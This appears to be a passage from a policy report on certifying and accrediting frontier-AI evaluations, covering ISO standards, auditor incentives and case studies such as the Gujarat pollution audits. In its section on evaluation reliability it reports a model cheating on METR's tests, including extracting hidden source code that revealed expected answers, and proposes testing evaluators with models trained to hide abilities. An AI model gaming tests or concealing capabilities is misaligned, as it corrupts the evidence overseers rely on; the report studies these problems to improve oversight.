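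According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests. A scheme for frontier models might accept the certificate as evidence of change control and record-keeping, and focus its own work on testing each new version. The resulting product certificate could cover the model itself, which the management-system certificate cannot, though its value would depend on the tests the scheme prescribes.

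These arguments show that a certificate is relevant to validity. The most important is the one about frameworks, which implies that the more a developer promises, the stricter its audit will be. An auditor has almost nothing to cite against a company that commits to "appropriate testing", whereas each detailed condition in a framework is another possible nonconformity. A developer could therefore make its audit easier by writing a vague framework, and it would receive the same certificate as a company with a detailed one.

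### Following a framework and measuring a danger

Even a perfect audit against a framework would leave a gap. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, proposes that an independent outsider assess whether a developer is complying with its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They acknowledge that reviews cost money, expose sensitive information and can damage a company's reputation. They suggest versions ranging from minimal to comprehensive.

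A compliance reviewer starts from the framework and can concentrate on the few decisions that matter most, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has 38 controls to cover. For Opus 5.5, a reviewer could check whether Anthropic ran the evaluations its policy calls for, whether the right people approved the CB-2 finding, and whether the company published its findings as promised. These checks are useful because the company's main safety commitments are voluntary.

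But a developer can follow its framework fully even if the framework's tests don't measure the danger. One developer might have a framework that prescribes the multiple-choice virology questions from the earlier example. If it runs exactly those questions and records everything, it complies fully, but its conclusion may still be worthless. A second developer with the same framework might skip the questions and pay for a careful laboratory study in which novices work with and without the model. It would violate its framework but learn far more about its model. A reviewer who reported accurately on compliance would pass the first developer and fail the second.

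Some outside evaluators assess a model's capabilities rather than its developer's compliance. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to learn whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It states that it was gathering evidence about capabilities and did not mean to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A compliance reviewer would check compliance without testing what the model can do. Anthropic could therefore cite both kinds of review for the same release without anyone outside the company having checked whether the capability evidence supports the finding that its policy requires.

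For biology, that step has had little outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release, but a firm that runs one exercise for a developer has not reviewed the developer's overall conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological risk. At a minimum, the reviewers want an assessor to see all the non-public evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They note that SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports, so it can be done.

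### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Suppose 100 developers each announce that a model is below a capability threshold, and 80 of those determinations are sound. Certifiers certify 90% of the developers with sound determinations, since good science and good administration tend to go together. They also certify 70% of the other developers, because most unsound determinations are well documented. Of the 86 certified developers, 72 have sound determinations, which is about 84%, compared with 80% of all the developers.

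That makes 72 certified developers with sound determinations and 14 with unsound ones. A buyer who learns that a developer holds a certificate can then be about 84% confident in its determination:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.72 / 0.86 ≈ 0.84

Before asking for the certificate, the buyer was 80% confident that the developer's capability threshold determination was sound. The certificate raises that to only 84%, because developers with unsound determinations obtain it almost as easily as those with sound ones.

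Now suppose an independent laboratory retests the models by its own method, and 90% of the sound determinations pass but only 20% of the unsound ones do. A pass raises the buyer's confidence from 80% to about 95%. If the laboratory instead reuses the developer's flawed questions, it will mostly repeat the developer's mistake. Suppose 80% of the unsound determinations then pass.

| Evidence about 100 developers | Sound determinations that pass | Unsound determinations that pass | Confidence after a pass |
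|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84% |
| Retest by an independent method | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% |
| Retest with the same flawed questions | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82% |

These percentages are made up, and a defender of certification could reasonably dispute the 70%. If auditors held developers to demanding frameworks and knew enough to challenge weak tests, perhaps only 40% of unsound determinations would come with a certificate. A certificate would then raise the buyer's confidence to 90%, which is worth paying for. Its value depends on how often unsound determinations come with a certificate, and a certifier can lower that rate only by checking things that the standards allow it to skip.

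A buyer would learn more from the lack of a certificate than from its presence. In the original example, 14 developers have no certificate, and only eight of those have sound determinations, so the buyer's confidence falls from 80% to 57%. This assumes every developer applied. A real developer may have no certificate because it never sought one, so the buyer would have to ask whether it had applied.

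The last row of the table is the most difficult for advocates of outside testing to accept. A second laboratory that repeats the same flawed questions adds less than a certificate does, even if its staff are competent and independent.

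## Accrediting the test or the claim instead of the management system

A retest is reliable only if its method is, and ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, covers methods directly. An accreditation assessor asks what evidence a laboratory has that each of its tests works, and how its results compare with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17029 fits a threshold determination even more closely, because under it a verifier attests to a claim, such as "this model is below the threshold."

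### What a laboratory would have to show

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate its methods, trace its measurements to a shared reference, evaluate their uncertainty, and compare its results with those of other laboratories.

**Method validation** means showing that a test is fit for its intended purpose. For food supplements, this includes the test's specificity, linearity, accuracy, precision and detection limits, according to Qalitex Laboratories' *ISO 17025 Requirements Explained* (2026). Most of these ideas carry over to the example developer's virology questions. The questions are specific if a high score reflects laboratory skill rather than memory of published exam papers. They are precise if repeated runs give about the same score. To show that they are accurate, the laboratory would need something like a study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and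 without help from various models.

Chemists also check a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the test detects it. An AI laboratory could similarly train a model to hide an ability and ask its testers, without telling them about the training, to bring the ability out. If they recovered only half of it, the laboratory would have good reason to distrust its low scores on other models.

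**Measurement uncertainty** is the range within which the true value plausibly lies. Suppose the developer's score of 52% came from 300 questions. The luck of which questions the test happened to include gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 58%, comfortably below the alarm level of 60%. But the laboratory must consider other sources of variation too. If differences in prompts and grading moved the score with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined margin would be:

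1.96 × √(2.9² + 4²) ≈ 9.7 points

The interval would then run from about 42% to 62%. The same score that seemed to show the model was below the 60% alarm level would no longer be enough to rule out that the model had reached it. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a clear decision rule for any statement that a result meets a specification. A cautious rule would count the model as below 60% only if the whole interval were below 60%.

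An interval like this doesn't account for an error that affects every run. If the testers left the model's refusals on in every run, and removing them would raise the score to 71%, the better figure lies outside the interval. Asking more questions would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong score without correcting the error.

**Traceability** links a result to a common reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations. A laboratory's balance can be traced to the kilogram, but there is no standard unit for how much an AI model helps someone work with a pathogen. Where a link to standard units is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts other references, such as certified reference materials. Laboratories that test AI could use a fixed open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. If most laboratories scored it at 55% and one got 40%, that laboratory would know to check its set-up.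 This would make scores comparable, but the test questions could still measure danger poorly.

**Proficiency testing** checks laboratories with blind samples. An organizer sends the same sample to each laboratory and often grades the results with a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / allowed standard deviation

A score above 3 or below −3 usually counts as a failure. Suppose six laboratories test the same model and report 49%, 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 70%. If the organizer takes the median, 52.5%, as the accepted value and allows a standard deviation of 4 points, the laboratory that reported 70% scores about 4.4 and fails, even though it may be the only one that removed the refusals. The organizer could avoid penalizing the best laboratory by using a model whose ability it already knew, such as one trained to hide a skill.

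### How a verifier would check a below-threshold claim

A verifier working to ISO/IEC 17029 would first need a more exact claim than "Our model is below the biological threshold", which leaves out the version, the tools and the state of the safeguards. The developer might rewrite it as "Version 3, tested with web search and without refusals, does not give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in producing a known biological weapon."

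The verifier would then separate the claims it can verify from those it can only validate, in the ISO sense of those words. It can verify whether version 3 scored 52% in September, because that is a past fact. A claim about what a novice could do with version 3 next spring can only be validated, because it concerns future use. The verifier can find such a claim plausible but cannot confirm that it is true.

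The engagement also needs rules, which ISO/IEC 17029 calls a programme. Verifiers of greenhouse gas emissions have detailed programmes that specify, for example, how large an error must be before it counts as material. Somebody would have to write a programme for capability thresholds. A sensible one would treat an error as material if correcting it could change the determination, which is probably true of a batch of refusals graded as wrong answers but not of a mislabelled log.

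Some of the evidence is easy to gather. If one answer in ten was a refusal, a verifier that read 20 randomly chosen answers would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The verifier could then pay an accredited laboratory to repeat the test without refusals, and ask virologists outside the company whether multiple-choice questions are a fair measure of laboratory skill. If the virologists disagreed, the verifier would have to say so or lower the level of assurance it offered. Someone not involved in this work would review it before the verifier issued its statement.

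ISO/IEC 17029 also covers facts that emerge after the verifier issues its statement. If researchers showed in February that better prompts raised the score to 71%, the verifier would have to consider whether the statement was still valid.

Verification also has weaknesses. A verifier normally gives its statement to the client, who could withhold an unfavourable one unless the programme required publication. The verifier must not have advised the developer on the claim, so firms that helped design the tests could not verify it. Without a demanding programme, the verifier might accept the developer's own choice of tests as the criterion, which would make verification close to a compliance review.

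### Inspection and product certification

Inspection suits arrangements that an expert can examine and judge. An inspector could check, for example, whether the computers used for hacking tests really have no route to the internet. But under the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, inspection bodies must still plan how they develop methods and validate any non-standard ones, according to UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026*. UKAS will assess every inspection body against the new edition from January 2028.

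Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 needs product requirements. In Britain, a government trust framework sets these for digital identity services, and Biometric Update reports that the certifier Kantara has gained accreditation to assess services against it. A scheme for frontier models would need an equally specific requirement on dangerous capabilities and an agreed test for it.

### What BSI's schemes and AIUC-1 attest

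BSI launched three AI assessments on 14 October 2026. It has announced accreditation for the first, a biometric pilot, but until BSI becomes a notified body, the pilot only prepares clients for the formal assessment.

The second tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarization tools. Biometric Update lists answer correctness, factual consistency and toxicity among the qualities measured. Testing the finished application captures the effects of a company's own data, prompts and safeguards. The test could show a hospital how often a chatbot gives patients wrong answers, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

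The third assesses how well a developer manages the risks of a specific product, using ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. A successful client receives a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust. This assessment is narrower than one of a whole company's management system, but it still covers how the developer manages risk rather than how large the risk is.

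AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance, owns the standard. An auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. It is then retested every quarter, which keeps the evidence more current than that behind a three-year certificate.

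Auditors describe themselves as authorized or accredited for AIUC-1, but their announcements do not show that a national accreditation body accredited them for it. Schellman (2026) calls itself the "first authorized auditor". Sensiba reports "provisional accreditation" and says full accreditation will follow a witness audit completed "to AIUC-1 standards". Both firms mention ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001. The scheme's owner therefore appears to accredit the auditors itself, without the peer evaluation that supports ANAB's decisions.

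The approval also covers the less technical half of the work. According to Schellman, the auditor collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. Neither announcement mentions an outside body assessing AIUC's own testing. A national accreditation body is not allowed to sell certification, but AIUC approves auditors and also tests, certifies and can insure agents. Its insurance business does give it a reason to test carefully.

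### Accredited AI testers in Singapore and Europe

On the same day as BSI's launch, Singapore announced the first five firms accredited under its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accredits the firms. Singapore's national accreditation body is a different organization, the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC). SAC's *Laboratory Accreditation* lists its requirements for laboratories, which include ISO/IEC 17025 and a policy on proficiency testing.

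The foundation checks a firm's technical competence in the particular tests it offers, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing language-model applications. It also examines the firm's finances, operations, track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

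AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also states that an assessment covers defined risks at the time of the test and does not extend to later updates to the system. Accreditation lasts 12 months, which suits a field where methods change quickly. It is free, so the foundation doesn't depend on fees from the firms it judges. But the foundation also introduces accredited firms to customers and wants to increase the supply of testers, which gives it some reason to approve applicants. Its published criteria do not mention uncertainty statements or comparisons between laboratories.

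Alex Leung, co-founder of the accredited firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run open-source benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. The programme is meant to solve this problem. Leung argues that tests must suit the application, its tools and the threats it faces. He is probably right, but somebody has to validate every customized test as a new method, and laboratories that each customize their tests will struggle to compare results.

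In August, the industry body CREST introduced a similar accreditation for cybersecurity firms that test the security of systems built on generative AI, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026).

Full ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation already exists for one part of AI, biometric testing. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French national accreditation body, COFRAC, has accredited CLR Labs for tests that include checking whether a fake fingerprint or face can fool a biometric system. International standards describe these tests. A laboratory can make the fake, present it to the sensor and see whether the system accepts it, so an assessor can tell whether the test worked.

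The wording of some other claims needs close reading. TÜV SÜD says its partner QuantPi, a testing company, runs its platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, which is a weaker claim than accreditation. In the release about its biometric accreditation, DEKRA (2026) calls itself an accredited certification body in one place and an accredited laboratory in another.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who vouches for the assessor |
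|---|---|---|
| BSI, biometric systems | The product's documentation, the provider's quality system and, where applicable, the model | An accreditation; designation as a notified body still to come |
| BSI, language-model performance | A finished application | Biometric Update names nobody |
| BSI, AI risk management | The management of one product's risks | Biometric Update names nobody |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Apparently AIUC, for the auditors |
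| Singapore's tester programme | AI applications, within each firm's approved tests | AI Verify Foundation |
| CLR Labs | Biometric systems | COFRAC, under ISO/IEC 17025 |

None of these schemes, as described, covers a developer's decision that a frontier model is below a biological threshold.

### How reliable current evaluations are

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

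| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

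METR met the laboratory requirement to evaluate uncertainty, and went further than many developers by publishing how each choice would have changed the result. It did not meet the requirement for a validated method for this model, because the last estimate lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

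How to score cheating depends on what the test is for. Someone measuring how much programming a model can do honestly should count it as failure. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its test environment should count a successful exploit as evidence of ability. If the claim is that a model falls below a capability threshold, counting cheating as failure is the less cautious choice because it lowers the score. A laboratory could write its choice into the decision rule before testing, but it would also have to detect the cheating. Singapore's new guide to testing agents recommends examining an agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output, which makes detecting cheating more likely.

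METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A verifier can reasonably combine such evidence, but it would need to check the scores its client supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Accreditation assessors would want to know how METR protected its impartiality under those terms.

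Two widely used benchmarks contained faulty problems. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a corrected edition of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that models often failed. It reported in February that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

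Both audits show that requirements for method validation were not met, because people had relied on the scores for a long time before anyone found the faults. In SWE-bench, rejecting correct solutions makes a model look weaker than it is, while familiar problems make it look stronger, and nobody can assume that the two effects cancel out. The audits do meet another laboratory requirement, to investigate and correct faulty work. Epoch could do so only because it kept control of the problems and was willing to announce that many were wrong.

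Government institutes have partly met the requirement for comparison between laboratories. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The US Commerce Department pointed out that small differences in method can affect the results. The institutes were working out a method together and had no accepted value for the model's ability, so the exercise was not a proficiency test. It also did not cover biological weapons, where agreement would matter more and the institutes would have to share hazardous test material.

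### Whether to accredit dangerous-capability tests now

The case for waiting is that accreditation would make test methods seem more reliable than they have been shown to be. A laboratory might be accredited only to run one set of virology questions, but buyers who saw the accreditation mark on its report would assume that the accreditation also covered the conclusion about biological weapons. TÜV SÜD, which would profit from more AI certification, says that few established procedures produce AI test results with the statistical validity and traceability that conformity assessment needs. Accreditation could also slow the improvement of tests, because a laboratory that has paid to validate a test has a reason to keep using it after it is no longer adequate for newer models.

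The case for starting to accredit AI testing laboratories is that ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a field to agree on its methods first. A laboratory can use a method it developed itself if it validates that method. An applicant with several hundred virology questions and no evidence of what they measure should fail, and everyone else would benefit from knowing why. Requiring uncertainty statements and comparisons would also produce evidence that few people now have a reason to collect. Standards are beginning to help. TechNode Global describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on Singapore's testing work, as a framework for making AI test results easier to reproduce and compare.

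The disagreement is over whether assessors would reject weak applicants. An assessor who is unsure how to judge a dangerous-capability test may accept a long validation file because it looks thorough. Laboratories also can't compare results on a frontier model unless its developer gives several of them the same version, and accreditation gives nobody the power to require this.

Laboratories can be compared before either problem is solved. An organizer could train copies of an open-weight model to hide various harmless skills, then send them to laboratories without saying which skills were hidden. If a laboratory repeatedly found them, an accreditation body could check that result without settling the scientific disputes itself. Accreditation could then begin with narrow tests, probably in cybersecurity, where a tester can watch a model break into a simulated network. Biology should come later,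 because the usual tests are substitutes for laboratory work that nobody can safely carry out in full.

If a laboratory gained accreditation for virology questions in the meantime, its report should give the score and the interval and state that the link to real laboratory work is unproven. The developer would then itself have to justify the inference from a score of 52% to "below the threshold", or pay a verifier to examine it.

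## Evidence on whether accredited and licensed auditors report accurately

Accreditation and licensing both assume that auditors will report honestly if their approval can be withdrawn. Other industries have relied on this assumption for decades. The best test comes from western India, where four economists changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors of several hundred factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

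Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside firm to audit them each year. The auditors take readings in three seasons and send a report to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards much like those of a licensing scheme. The board recertifies each audit team every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

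These rules did little good. Plants that reported paying for an audit under this system paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

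- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

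Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows concern airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
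| Particle readings that the repeat checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of particle readings from repeat checks were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' own readings. The auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit because those showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

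Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was randomly assigned to than at plants that hired it. These firms knew how to measure pollution, so stricter education or experience requirements would not have fixed their reports. This is a problem for accreditation because accreditors put much of their effort into checking competence.

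The new system also reduced pollution at the plants. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

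Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the board's penalties. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest report that a model has reached a capability threshold would similarly change little if neither the developer nor a regulator had to act on it.

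The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another, because without random assignment plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without repeat checks auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

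### Which parts AI regulators could copy

A state could adopt the proposals to assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool without waiting for better tests, because neither proposal depends on agreement about how to measure danger. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs. Such assignments would suit frontier AI, because an evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's internal tools.

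Repeat checks are harder to use in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants, in the same places and with the same procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap suggested that the auditor had reported inaccurately. But two honest teams that test a frontier model with different prompts might get scores of 52% and 60%. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the second result, they would learn to copy the checker's method even if it was a poor one.

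Some facts about an evaluation can, however, be checked the way the audits in Gujarat were. A second team could arrive unannounced and establish which version of the model the evaluator tested, how many attempts it made, whether refusals were enabled and whether the stored transcripts support the reported score. These checks would deter fabrication, which was the problem in Gujarat, but would not show whether the questions measured the danger.

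### Whether ISO certificates go with better results

A management-system certificate contains no measurement that a second team could repeat, so researchers have compared outcomes at certified and uncertified companies. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly at the certified companies, but the total cost of injuries did not.

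Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record.

All such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run companies may be keener to do so. *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002) compared 400 certified companies in Spain's Basque region with 400 uncertified ones. The certified companies performed better, but they had already done so before certification, and the researchers found no evidence that certification improved their results. Matching companies on their past records reduces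 this problem but can't remove differences that the records don't show, such as a new manager who both tightens production and applies for a certificate.

A company can also hold a certificate without following the standard closely. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of ISO 9000-certified firms in China, found that firms took the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them and seemed likely to penalize lapses. A hospital group that asks a developer how it uses its AI management system may therefore get more from the certificate than one that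 only files a copy.

These studies modestly support certification. They measured sales, survival, injuries and emissions, which are common enough to count. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 could compare customer complaints or software failures at certified and uncertified companies, but it would need many companies and several years of data. It could not use catastrophes as an outcome because they are too rare.

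### Three failures under recognized certifiers and raters

In 2010, French authorities discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system as a notified body under EU law. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them, and never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

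TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that the law had not required it to test the product. The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to such manufacturers at least once every five years.

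The PIP case shows that an auditor can find a manufacturer's quality system in order while the manufacturer uses a different material from the one it documented. An AI developer could similarly show auditors a file on one version of a model and release another. Auditors would catch this by checking that the released version is the one in the test log. In the same way, comparing PIP's silicone purchases with its production might have exposed the substitution.

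In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, RINA, an accredited Italian certifier, had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers fire safety. A local firm had inspected the factory on RINA's behalf. RINA denied wrongdoing. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but that doesn't explain why a building with such poor escape routes had just been certified.

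The barred windows were in plain view, unlike PIP's silicone, so the failure was more in the quality of the inspection than in the limits of the standard. Subcontracting made it harder to see who was responsible. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this by forbidding certifiers to outsource AI management-system audits. Even with such a rule, an accreditation assessor who wasn't at the inspection would have had only the paperwork to judge it by.

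Before 2008, credit-rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to many securities built from risky American mortgages. The US government recognized the agencies, and the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a security did not deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

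The agencies answered that ratings were opinions about the future and that few people had foreseen a nationwide fall in house prices. This is a serious defence, since an honest forecaster can be badly wrong, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarize suggest it is incomplete. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

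Griffin and Tang's comparison holds the employer constant, much like the Gujarat experiment's comparison of firms that worked under both systems. In both cases the commercial relationship with the client seems to have affected judgement. Yet when the Gujarat results appeared in 2013, the researchers knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. The law that created the PCAOB also restricted the other services that auditors could sell, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Penalties can also be small. Scholl notes that accountants for FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

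### What AI auditors wanted in 2022

AI auditors asked for oversight of their own field before any law required AI audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits. It also drew on 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviews with ten industry leaders. It recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation and "potentially, accreditation" of auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold anyone accountable unless the institutions around them were carefully designed.

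The survey shows what people in the field wanted, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of whether accreditation makes audits more accurate. Established auditors may also gain from accreditation because it keeps out cheaper competitors. Both papers predate the current frontier models and ISO/IEC 42001, and much of the auditing they discuss concerns bias and other everyday harms.

### New York City's bias audits

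New York City then made audits mandatory without requiring auditors to be accredited. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July, according to the city's consumer and worker protection agency, DCWP.

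The auditor calculates the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules largely let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

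For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a hiring tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law didn't apply, or may have hidden an unfavourable report. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

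The researchers also found that employers have a reason to hide a bad result. An employer that ignores the law risks fines of at most $1,500 a day for one violation, or $547,500 a year, while publishing an audit that shows a low ratio could invite a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with poor results didn't publish them.

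Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many had serious faults, including missing demographic data and measures that did not reflect how employers used the tools. For example, when a tool scores applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, this measure could miss a severe imbalance among those interviewed.

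Missing data can change a result from acceptable to suspect. Say a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If 20 of those were men, ten of whom advanced, and 30 were women, none of whom advanced, the ratio for all applicants would be:

(45 / 130) / (60 / 120) ≈ 0.69

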